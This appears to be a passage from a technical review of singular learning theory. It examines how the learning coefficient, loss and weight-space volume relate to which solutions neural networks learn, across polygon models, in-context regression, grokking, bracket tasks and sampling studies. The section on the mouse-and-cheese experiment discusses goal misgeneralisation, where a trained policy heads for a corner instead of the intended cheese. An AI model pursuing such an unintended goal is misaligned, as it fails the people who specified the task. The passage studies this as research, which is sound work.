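The agreement with 601 may be partly luck. Chen and colleagues define the model's probabilities with an exponent of half the squared error, but the losses in the table leave out the half. Restoring it moves the two-term crossover to about 1,010 examples, or about 1,300 with the prior term, which is twice what the samples show. The calculation also leaves out other constants. The 5-gon's three free parameters can vary only within limits, because the sixth arrow has to stay short and its bias negative. At most a few per cent of the prior meets those conditions, which counts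 against the 5-gon at least as much as being further from zero counts against the 6-gon. This would lower the crossover, and the curvature of the loss would shift it again. The samples at 1,000 examples still included a cluster of 5-gons, although the formula without the half favours the 6-gon by about 1,700 to one there. So the half may well belong in the calculation, with the missing constants accounting for the difference.

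The number of copies of each solution hardly matters here because the two counts are similar. Six features can be arranged around a hexagon in 120 distinct orders. The pentagon has 144 arrangements, counting the choice of which feature to leave out.

### What gradient descent did with the polygons

Chen and colleagues also trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting either near a four-arrow solution or from posterior samples for a dataset of 100 examples. The loss stayed level for long periods, which matched known solutions, and dropped suddenly between them. One network moved from a variant of the 4-gon to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon. The estimated λ rose at each drop in loss.

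No observed run of gradient descent turned a 5-gon into a 6-gon, even though most of the posterior is on the 6-gon at 1,000 examples. Gradient descent did move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, although the posterior samples at that size contained fewer 5⁺-gons than 5-gons. It followed an available path to lower loss and ended in a region that ranks third in posterior probability. A barrier of higher loss may separate the 5-gon from the 6-gon. The posterior sampler also had trouble moving between regions on larger datasets. At 4,000 examples, most of its chains began in the 5⁺-gon's region and rarely left, and only one of those found the 6-gon.

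Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has a matching transition in the posterior, though not the other way round. Ignoring the constants, any move to a lower loss and a higher λ has a matching crossover in the posterior at some dataset size. Gradient descent tends to lower the loss anyway, so the claim is mostly that λ rises when the loss drops. It can't be used to predict when a transition will happen, or which of several possible transitions a network will make.

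### Learning a method or memorising the tasks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a problem with two good solutions. A task is a hidden list of eight weights. Each training sequence contains 16 examples from one task, and each example is a random list of eight numbers followed by their weighted sum, plus noise. The transformer has to predict each sum from the examples before it. Before training, Carroll and colleagues drew M tasks from a bell curve, and every training sequence used one of them.

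One solution is ridge regression, which fits eight weights to the examples seen so far, with a penalty on large weights. It works just as well on tasks outside the training set. The other solution memorises the M training tasks and averages them, counting a task more the better it fits the examples so far. For any finite M this is the best predictor on the training data, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a large enough set of tasks is hard to distinguish from the bell curve they were drawn from.

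The fully trained transformers behaved like the memorising predictor with 128 tasks or fewer, and like ridge regression with 362 or more. Those with 182 and 256 tasks finished in between, and their loss was still falling slowly when training stopped.

For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialised in the training tasks. The error began to rise after about 2,600 of the 150,000 training steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

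Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and λ. With very few tasks, memorising them has a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge regression, so the network should memorise them from the start. With more tasks, memorising still has the lower loss but has a higher λ, so the network should learn ridge regression first. With many tasks, memorising lowers the loss only slightly but raises λ a lot, so the network should stay with ridge regression for a long time.

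The estimates of λ partly support this account. For networks that memorised, λ̂ rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour begins, although networks with six and eight tasks already showed a partial detour. Above 32 tasks the estimates levelled off, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. A network that memorises 128 tasks has to store 1,024 numbers, compared with 256 for 32 tasks. If each extra number constrained one more direction in weight space, λ would rise by 384.

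Carroll and colleagues suggest that the transformers may have memorised the tasks incompletely. The estimator could also be too coarse. They used nβ = 30, so a fully constrained direction raises the sampled loss by 1/60. With 128 tasks, each task appears in fewer than 1% of sequences, so damage to the weights that store it has little effect on the average loss. Even a real plateau would be compatible with the explanation, because the crossover depends on the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. If only the difference in loss shrinks, the switch to memorising still comes later.

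The sampling chains for the networks trained on few tasks had also not fully settled, which tends to make λ̂ too low and would exaggerate the rise with M. The figure for ridge regression comes from networks trained on many tasks and the figures for memorising from networks trained on few, and nobody has measured both solutions under the same loss.

The networks trained on 362 or more tasks are a bigger problem for the Bayesian explanation. After 15 examples, ridge regression still has an average extra squared error of more than 0.1, because the examples are noisy. A predictor that has memorised 362 tasks will almost always have identified the right one by then. Averaged over the whole sequence, memorising therefore lowers the loss by at least 0.006. Training used 153.6 million sequences. If each sequence counts as one data point, memorising would have to raise λ by about 49,000 for a Bayesian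 learner to stay with ridge regression. That increase seems far too large for storing 2,896 numbers.

Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations: the transformer may be too small to memorise so many tasks, training may have been too short, or the weights may become harder to change late in training. Gradient descent may also not make the same trade-off as a Bayesian learner. They reach no firm conclusion. The trade-off predicts the order in which the two solutions appear better than it predicts when the switch happens.

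### Other explanations for the detour

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found the same detour in much simpler models. Their main model is a kernel machine, which computes a fixed set of features from its input and learns only how to weight them. With rotation-invariant kernels, such a model learns simple polynomials of its input before more complicated ones.

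On the regression problem, the model first learns to use the average of the training tasks. It then learns terms of degree three, which multiply an earlier example's inputs, that example's sum and the new inputs. Adding these up over a long sequence gives approximately the right task, whether or not it was in the training set, so at this stage the model behaves much like ridge regression. Higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as how lopsided their distribution is, and move the predictions towards the memorised tasks. Ridge regression is therefore approximately the memorising solution before the model learns these higher-degree terms.

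Turnbull and Simon checked this with a network whose first layer stays frozen at random values. Its error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising predictor after 100,000 to a million samples and rose again after about ten million. In another test they used only four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal spread in all directions. The network learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly and had still not memorised the four after a billion samples, so a small number of tasks is evidently not enough to cause memorisation.

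In models of this kind, the loss is a quadratic function of the trained weights, so the low-loss settings form a single valley. The detour therefore happens without competition between two separate regions. λ still matters, because more directions in the valley count as constrained as the number of samples grows, as they did at finer scales in Pythia-1B. Loss falls and measured complexity rises, as in Carroll and colleagues' account, but there is only one region to rank.

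Turnbull and Simon then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which do learn their own features. All the training sets had 256 tasks with the same average and spread, but they differed in their fourth cumulant. This is a measure of kurtosis, or how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is zero for a bell curve. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then memorised. When they reduced the fourth cumulant to 30% of its original value, memorisation began later, and when they removed it, the transformer kept generalising throughout training.

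This is hard to explain by the number of tasks the network has to store, since that number was always 256. That explanation would fit better if the arrangement of the tasks also changed the λ of the memorising solution, but nobody has measured that. The analysis also covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) gives a different account, based on a classification task. A one-layer transformer is given a list of labelled items and has to label one of them again. It can either memorise each item's label during training or find the item in the list and copy its label. In the paper's simplified model, separate parts of the network learn to memorise and to copy, and their outputs add up. The part that learns faster removes most of the loss, leaving the other little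 to learn from.

The transformer memorised when there were fewer than about 10,000 different items and learned to copy when there were well over that number. Close to the threshold, some random seeds gave one solution and some gave the other, with few runs in between. Nguyen and Reddy trace this to the starting weights, because the time needed to learn copying depends on them exponentially. Both kinds of run have the same data and architecture, so each region has the same volume and λ value in both. A ranking could at best predict how often each solution appears.

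Copying also faded late in training, but only when Nguyen and Reddy penalised large weights more heavily in the attention head than in the rest of the network. This can't be what happened in the regression experiments, because Carroll and colleagues used no such penalty.

### The mouse and the cheese

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the policy's regret is how far its average reward falls below the best achievable. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends Watanabe's theory to this setting by replacing loss with regret. The posterior then weights each policy by e^(−n·regret) times its prior density, where n is the number of episodes.

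The episodes used to estimate regret usually come from earlier versions of the policy, so Elliott and colleagues weight each episode by its probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the actions. Elliott and colleagues prove that, to leading order, the free energy of a region is again n times the regret plus λ·ln n.

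The theorem requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy's average reward from the same starting position. This holds in environments without chance events if the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails in a game of dice, where a lucky roll can earn more than the average. Regions whose best policy is suboptimal must also meet a further condition, which has to be checked case by case. Comparing a simple policy with an accurate one usually requires this check, because the simple policy is usually suboptimal.

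The policy that the posterior favours at a given n also depends on the size of the rewards. Log-likelihood has a natural scale, but the designer chooses the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the regret and leaves λ unchanged, so the accurate policy overtakes the simple one after fewer episodes.

In the experiment, a mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid looking for cheese, and it earns more for arriving sooner. Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks with the cheese in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest. Training typically passed through three policies:

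| Policy | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Head straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret dropped and λ̂ rose sharply at each change of policy. The policies came in the order the theory predicts, though the middle one did not always appear. When Elliott and colleagues reduced the penalty for arriving late, the networks stayed with the first policy for longer, and in some settings they went directly to the third.

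When the cheese is in a random position, a mouse heading for the corner cannot reach it about 71% of the time, which gives the second policy a regret of about 0.37. The second and third policies differ in λ̂ by 203, so the third should overtake the second in the posterior at roughly 4,600 episodes. One network was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, each using a whole batch of episodes, so gradient descent probably stayed with the simpler policy for much longer than the posterior would have. The networks in the regression experiments also kept the simpler solution for longer than the Bayesian calculation predicts.

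The rise in λ̂ could partly be the artefact seen in Pythia, where the estimate can go up simply because the trained network improves. That artefact can't explain everything here, because λ̂ fell gradually during the third phase while the policy and its regret hardly changed. The fall also complicates a ranking, because networks with nearly the same behaviour and regret had different coefficients, so a λ̂ from one moment in training doesn't characterise a policy.

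Elliott and colleagues relate their result to goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. If training had stopped during the second phase, the mouse would have favoured the corner over the cheese. Under the free energy formula, this can happen when the unintended policy is simple enough to offset its higher regret.

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, both policies have zero regret. Earlier work that Elliott and colleagues cite found that networks trained this way go to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. The corner policy's lower coefficient (126, compared with 329 for the cheese policy) may not explain this, because both estimates come from episodes in which the cheese moved around. If the cheese never moves, the weights that guide the mouse to other positions no longer affect the regret, so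 they stop adding to the coefficient. The gap between the two policies could shrink or disappear, so ranking them at equal regret would require new estimates from episodes with the cheese in the corner.

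## Does the learning coefficient predict which of two equal-loss algorithms is learned?

In the bracket task, what networks learned shifted with the learning coefficient λ, but λ did not predict how often each rule appeared. When Wang and Murfet changed the training strings in a way that raised the nesting rule's estimated λ, every network they trained learned to count. The new strings may also have made nesting slower to learn, which could have had the same effect. In networks that memorise first and generalise later, the estimated λ falls as the network starts to generalise, but it is little help in predicting when that will happen.

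### Choosing strings that raise one coefficient

Wang and Murfet test which rule a network has learned by measuring how often it labels strings like ))(( false. This out-of-distribution accuracy is near 0 for a counting network and near 1 for a nesting network. To change this accuracy without showing the network which rule is correct, they added only training strings that both rules reject.

They chose the strings by their susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to a small push. Here the push is a little extra weight on one training string x. Wang and Murfet run SGLD around a trained network and record two numbers at each sampled setting w: the average loss L(w) and the loss ℓₓ(w) on that string. The susceptibility is

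χₓ = −Cov[L(w), ℓₓ(w) − L(w)].

If χₓ is positive, giving x more weight moves the samples to settings with a higher average loss, which Wang and Murfet treat as a rise in λ.

"Patterning" is the name for running this calculation backwards, from a desired change in the network to the data that should produce it. Here the goal is to favour nesting by lowering its λ and raising the λ of counting. If the two rules' susceptibilities are about equally large overall, the smallest change to the data that does this adds weight to each string in proportion to its susceptibility for counting minus its susceptibility for nesting.

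Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks and compared the three networks closest to nesting with the three closest to counting. Two kinds of string stood out:

- **Almost nested** strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). Their susceptibility was high in nesting networks.
- **Almost equal** strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and their running total spends at least as long below zero as above it, as in )))(. Their susceptibility was high in counting networks.

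Some of the strings that most favoured nesting were correctly nested, but Wang and Murfet saw no clear pattern in these and left them out.

Both kinds are rare in random data. About 500 of 100,000 randomly generated strings are almost nested, and about 3,700 are almost equal. In the new datasets, they made up roughly 37% and 70% of the strings labelled false, respectively.

### What the retrained networks learned

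Wang and Murfet estimated λ on each dataset for 15 of the original networks, then trained 100 new networks per dataset.

| Training data | λ̂ of counting networks | λ̂ of nesting networks | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| Extra almost nested strings | Hardly changed | Rose substantially | 0.004 |
| Extra almost equal strings | Fell | Fell much further | 0.497 |

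The almost nested strings worked as intended, and all 100 networks learned to count. The almost equal strings were meant to raise the λ of counting, but λ̂ fell for both rules. It fell more for nesting, so nesting's λ̂ still decreased relative to counting's, and nesting became more common. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may not work for changes this large.

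They plot the coefficients on the original data but discuss only how the coefficients changed, not which rule had the lower one. So their result concerns whether a shift in λ goes with a shift in what networks learn, and does not establish that λ would have predicted that counting would be the more common rule.

The frequencies are also hard to reconcile with the posterior. The original dataset has 200,000 strings, each used five times, so at equal loss a difference of one in λ should make one rule about 200,000 times as probable as the other. If we treat 0.310 as the share of nesting networks, counting was only 2.2 times as common, which corresponds to a difference in λ of about 0.07 unless the constants cancelled a larger one. The change from 0.310 to 0.497 corresponds to a shift of about another 0.07. A mixture of outcomes is easier to explain if the starting weights often determine which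 rule a network learns.

This also makes the rise to 0.497 less certain. The 100 networks combine ten random seeds with ten orderings of the data. If the seed largely determines the rule, the networks amount to something closer to ten independent runs, and a rise of this size could be due to chance. The drop to 0.004 is much less likely to be.

### Problems with the measured coefficients

Susceptibility is an imperfect guide to λ, even for tiny changes to the data. It uses the new data to draw samples but the old loss to evaluate them, whereas the coefficient on the new data uses the new loss for both steps. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in some direction, and the sampler uses the settings from the bracket task, nβ = 100 and γ = 500. That direction then contributes 0.083 to λ̂. If the new strings double the curvature, the samples stay closer to the trained network, so the contribution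 measured with the old loss falls to 0.071, while the contribution measured with the new loss rises to 0.143.

With these settings, a direction must also have a curvature of γ/(nβ) = 5 to contribute half its maximum, so the estimates may reflect steepness more than the number of constrained directions, as they did in Pythia-1B.

Wang and Murfet measured the new coefficients on networks trained on the old data, and these networks may not be at a minimum of the new loss. If they aren't, the sampler can move to parameters with lower loss, which lowers λ̂. With Wang and Murfet's settings, a gradient of length 0.5 in directions with little curvature would lower λ̂ by about 5. This effect could explain some of the unexpected fall in λ̂ on the almost equal data.

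A deeper problem is that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no minimum at any finite weights when a network can label every training string correctly. For example, a classifier with a single weight w might have the loss ln(1 + e^(−w)), which is about e^(−w) when w is large. Under a standard normal prior, tightening the loss tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the volume by more than 5,000, and tightening it again to 0.001 divides the volume by a further factor of more than 800,000. The exponent keeps growing as the tolerance shrinks, so the learning coefficient λ does not exist for this classifier.

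With weight decay, training can stop where the slope of the loss balances the pull of the decay, but this point is not a minimum of the loss alone. Decay also means that two solutions with equal loss can have different penalised losses. The networks that Wang and Murfet measured used a decay of 0.001. If this acts as a penalty of 0.0005 times the sum of the squared weights, two equal-loss solutions whose sums differ by 10 differ by 0.005 in penalised loss. Over 200,000 strings, that shifts the log-odds by 1,000, as much as a difference of 82 in λ.

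Even without weight decay, a gap of 0.0001 in average loss would change the free energy by 20 over the same data, while a difference of one in λ would change it by 12.2. Adding thousands of strings on which one rule's predictions are less confident could easily create a gap that small.

### Difficulty as a rival explanation

The new strings may have changed how quickly gradient descent learns each rule. In an almost nested string, the running total drops below zero only at the last two brackets, which gives a network little signal for learning to detect such drops. In an almost equal string, the total often stays below zero for much longer, but the count is off by only two. Almost nested strings therefore plausibly slow down learning of the nesting rule, and almost equal strings slow down learning of the counting rule. If training settles on whichever rule starts working first, this predicts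 both shifts without using λ.

The two explanations are hard to separate because a string that is difficult for a rule may affect both the rule's λ and how fast the network learns it. Wang and Murfet do not report how fast the network learns each rule on the new data. A more decisive experiment would compare datasets on which the network learns the two rules equally fast but the rules have different values of λ.

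The same weakness is more obvious in their other main experiment. In a small language model, they used susceptibilities to find the words most closely tied to induction, the rule of repeating whatever followed a word's earlier occurrence. Giving these words no weight in training almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them four times the usual weight made the heads form sooner and often produced three instead of one or two. But induction helps to predict these very words, so almost any theory of learning would predict this result. The bracket experiment is more informative because the added strings have the same label under both rules.

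Another test would change the architecture and keep the data fixed. Li and colleagues' one-layer transformers never learned nesting, and their two-layer models learned it more readily than three-layer ones. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports that LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule in a similar task. If λ determines which rule is learned, the rule with the lower λ should change with the architecture. Finding this would be stronger evidence than a shift on altered data, although architecture also affects learning speed.

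### Memorising first, generalising later

Grokking is another case where we can compare solutions with nearly equal training loss. A network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts to generalise. The order was reversed in the in-context regression experiments, where memorising came second.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracks λ̂ through this process in networks learning addition modulo 53. The networks have one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their inputs. Training minimises squared error, which avoids the problem of a minimum at infinity. Averaged over 100 seeds, λ̂ rose to a peak after the networks had fitted the training data, then fell while accuracy on new data climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. We would expect this if the generalising solution has the lower λ.

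During the switch to generalisation, λ̂ added little to what a simpler measurement, the sum of the curvatures of the loss, already showed. Both peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. They diverged only after accuracy on new data had levelled off, when λ̂ kept falling and the sum of the curvatures began to rise.

The paper also derives formulas for the two coefficients. For addition modulo p with K neurons, they give

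memorising: λ ≤ ½·p·K

generalising: λ = ½·K·(3p − 1).

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising solution has a λ of at most 27,136, while the generalising solution's λ is 80,896. The measurements suggest the opposite ranking. The paper calls the generalising formula a reference value and notes that K should be replaced by the number of neurons effectively in use, if that is smaller. The generalising solution could then have the lower λ only if it used at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons. In the experiments, the final λ̂ grew in proportion to network width, so wider networks did not all settle on the same small solution.

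The two formulas also count different things. The memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, so it omits 108,544 weights that can change in the real network. The generalising formula counts 161,792 constraints, which is too many for this task. There are only 53² = 2,809 possible additions, each with 53 outputs, so the loss is a sum of at most 148,877 squares and can curve in at most that many directions at an exact solution. We therefore can't use the formulas to determine which solution has the lower λ in the trained networks.

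A network that memorises can apparently have a lower learning coefficient than one that generalises. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) mentions a test on sine waves in which a wide ReLU network that memorised had a smaller estimated coefficient, λ̂, than a linear model that generalised. The two models had different architectures, so they were not alternative solutions in the same weight space.

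### Predicting when the switch happens

The free energy formula depends on the number of training examples but not on training time. In grokking the dataset stays the same, so the formula can favour the generalising solution from the start while the network goes on memorising for thousands of steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* therefore treats the timing as a separate question about how the optimiser moves. The peak in λ̂ comes before the networks generalise, but it is only recognisable as a peak once the estimate has started to fall.

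Lakkapragada used an idea from chemistry to hypothesise that the time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and 168 grokked. For these, a line fitted to the logarithm of the waiting time against the change in free energy had a negative slope, but the fit was poor. Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as support, although the formula as printed implies a positive one.

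A second test used 60 of the small networks that arrange features into polygons. The slope was positive but became negative when Lakkapragada used a different method to detect the transitions. Lakkapragada called this test inconclusive.

In the chemical analogy, a reaction's speed depends on the height of the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products, not on how much energy the reaction releases overall. This probably explains the weak results, because two solutions with a given difference in free energy could have a low barrier between them or a very high one. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work.

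The estimates are another source of error. Lakkapragada also applied the estimator to polynomial regression, where λ should be about half the number of coefficients, and the results were too low. Lakkapragada attributes this to restricting the inputs to between −1 and 1. High powers of such numbers are tiny, so their coefficients have little effect on the loss and could vary during sampling almost as if they were free parameters.

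The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also affect which solution a network learns. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) examines modular addition with an amount of training data near the threshold between memorising and generalising, where both solutions can be stable. Small learning rates were more likely to lead to the generalising solution because the network stayed near it, while large ones tended to carry the network to a memorising solution. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the loss function, so each solution has the same λ at small and large learning rates.

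## Does gradient descent favour regions with more volume?

In small networks, gradient descent tends to find the kinds of solution that fill a lot of weight space, but how often it finds each kind is not proportional to its volume. It often reaches solutions that do better on new data than a typical network that fits the same training set. Changing the scale of the starting weights can also change which solutions it finds without changing how common each one is among random networks.

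Researchers disagree about why trained networks generalise. Under the volume hypothesis, almost any method that reaches a low loss will find a solution that generalises, because most low-loss parameter settings do. Under the rival view, networks generalise because gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning that it reaches some solutions more readily than others that fit equally well. For example, when a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual loss converges to the line with the widest margin. One test of the two views is to pick networks at random from all those that fit the training data and compare them with trained ones.

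### Drawing networks at random

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often gradient descent and random sampling produce the same functions. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same two-class problem, stopped each one when it first labelled every training example correctly, and recorded its labels on a test set. Each pattern of test labels counted as a different function. They then estimated how often random networks that fit the training data would produce each pattern. These probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent mostly found functions near the top of the range. Batch size and the choice of optimiser had smaller effects.

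The estimates for random networks came from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. When probabilities vary this much, errors of a factor of ten or a hundred are possible even with a strong correlation, and they are large enough to reverse the order of two functions with similar probabilities.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. On very small training sets, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor starting point for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights of that size produce such large outputs that the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network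 classifies every example correctly, so SGD stops improving the network early.

Peleg and Hein used 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guessed networks averaged 82.8%. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The guessed networks did equally well at either scale, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks doesn't change which class they choose. The volumes were the same in both comparisons, so they cannot explain SGD's gain of nearly 13 points.

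### Counting networks by their accuracy

Guessing becomes impractical as the number of examples and classes grows. A network that labels at random fits 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 tries, but 600 ten-class examples only once in 10^600. Pakman and colleagues therefore used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. Every weight in their networks is +1 or −1, so they measure volume by counting weight settings.

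Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The algorithm starts by assuming that every g is 1, then corrects these values during a random walk through weight space:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually three to nine, and work out the new scores A′ and Q′.
2. Keep the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
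3. Multiply g for the current pair of scores by a factor f, which starts at e (about 2.718), and record a visit to that pair.
4. Repeat until the visits are spread evenly, for example until the least visited pair has 80% of the average. Then clear the record of visits, replace f with its square root, and continue.

Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln f had fallen to 2^(−17), which takes 17 square roots.

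Suppose one pair of scores has a million times as many settings as another. An ordinary random walk would hardly ever visit the rarer pair. If the values of g are correct, step 2 accepts only one in a million moves from the rarer pair to the more common one, so the walk spends equal time at both. If the value of g for a pair is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and step 3 raises the value.

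Replica exchange speeds up the search by running several walks in parallel, each over its own range of scores, and occasionally swapping networks between walks whose ranges overlap. Each step still requires testing the network on the whole training set and 10,000 test images. The longest run took 645 hours, with 969 million steps per walk.

The experiments trained three small image classifiers on 30, 300 or 600 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862. For each combination, Pakman and colleagues found the test accuracy shared by the largest number of networks that fit the training set perfectly. A network chosen at random from these would almost certainly have close to this accuracy. Each cell below gives this typical accuracy, then the average for gradient descent on the whole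 training set, then the average for SGD, all in per cent.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
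| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient descent did better than the typical network in every case. When each step used the whole training set, its average lead fell from 27 points with 30 images to 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as the training set grows. But four of the 12 leads grew between 300 and 600 images, three of them by only about a point.

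The narrowing gap in accuracy is weaker evidence that gradient descent favours regions with more volume than it looks, partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For the base network on MNIST, typical networks made 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

For a ranking, the rarity of the networks that gradient descent finds matters more than how far their accuracy is from the typical accuracy. Pakman and colleagues found that the number of networks falls off more sharply on either side of the typical accuracy as the training set grows. If the logarithm of this number falls with the square of the distance from the peak, a curve six times as steep makes networks 11 points from the peak as rare as networks 27 points away were before. If the curve has steepened more than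 that, gradient descent has moved further from sampling by volume, even though the gap in accuracy has narrowed. Each count covered a range only ten points wide, so most did not extend to the accuracy that gradient descent reached.

The binary weights may also weaken the effect of volume. They are never zero, so they cannot switch off unused units the way zero weights do in the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. The unused units must instead cancel each other out, which constrains more weights.

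Studies also disagree about whether randomly chosen solutions generalise better in wider or deeper networks. Pakman and colleagues found that these solutions generalised better in wider networks, while Peleg and Hein found that width made little difference and greater depth made them generalise worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorisation, a simpler model, they get worse with width and better with depth.

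### When typical networks do better

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a related sampler for continuous weights and got a result more favourable to volume. Across four tasks, typical networks with a low training loss generally did at least as well on new data as networks trained by SGD. According to the version published in 2026, this advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

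Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to Yang and colleagues' use of more data. But two of Yang and colleagues' training sets had only 40 points and 250 images. The networks trained on them were also small, with 116 and 362 weights, so they had roughly 40 to 90 times as much data per weight as Pakman and colleagues' base network had with 600 images. If the amount of data does explain the disagreement, the relevant quantity is probably data per weight.

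Theory also supports the claim that randomly chosen networks generalise. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues to continuous weights. If a ReLU network of width w and depth d closely reproduces the target function, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about w·d·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 3, the numerator is 60,000, although the large network has more than two million weights. The proof relies on the small network still working when every weight changes slightly, which gives its larger equivalents a positive volume. A version of the theorem allows some wrong labels. None of this shows that gradient descent chooses networks as a random sampler would.

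Gradient descent can also be worse than random sampling at finding solutions that generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the memorising phase of grokking to a liquid that cools too quickly and sets as glass. Gradient descent lowers the loss so fast that it can trap the network in a memorising solution, even though solutions that generalise are more common at the same loss.

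### Volume and the size of the training set

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) tested whether volume explains why training on a small dataset doesn't find the better solutions that a larger dataset would produce. They trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the volume around each network using only the loss on the small dataset. They used the straight-line method with 500 random directions and usually a loss cutoff of 0.1.

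Measured on 60 MNIST images, networks trained on only those images had a much larger volume than networks trained on all 60,000, but they were less accurate on new images (67.5% compared with 97.7%). Fan and colleagues conclude that the better solutions have too little volume for training to find them with so little data. A simpler explanation is that once a network fits the 60 images, the gradient almost vanishes and nothing pushes the weights towards fitting the other 59,940. Gradient descent would therefore miss the better solutions even if their volume were large.

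Volumes nearly always shrank as the dataset grew. On the image tasks, the distance to the cutoff followed a power law in the number of images. For one MNIST network the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened the distance by about a third. In a network with 100,000 weights, that would divide the volume by about 10^18,000.

On two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97, the networks that training found sometimes had less volume than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these smaller regions that their total volume is large. This is possible, but it makes the volume hypothesis hard to test without estimating how many regions there are.

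In the modular arithmetic task, the volume also shrank steadily as the networks went from memorising to generalising, while the training loss hardly changed. In the grokking experiments modulo 53, the estimated learning coefficient λ̂ fell during the same transition, which would suggest a more degenerate region. The two experiments used different networks and tolerances, so both results can be right, but measured volume and λ̂ can evidently suggest opposite changes in degeneracy.

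### Same accuracy, different mechanism

The sampling studies sort networks by test accuracy or test loss, not by mechanism. Counting and nesting networks both label every ordinary test string correctly, so the Wang–Landau method would put them in the same group. Mingard and colleagues sorted networks more finely, by the label they gave each test example, but this still groups mechanisms that agree on the whole test set.

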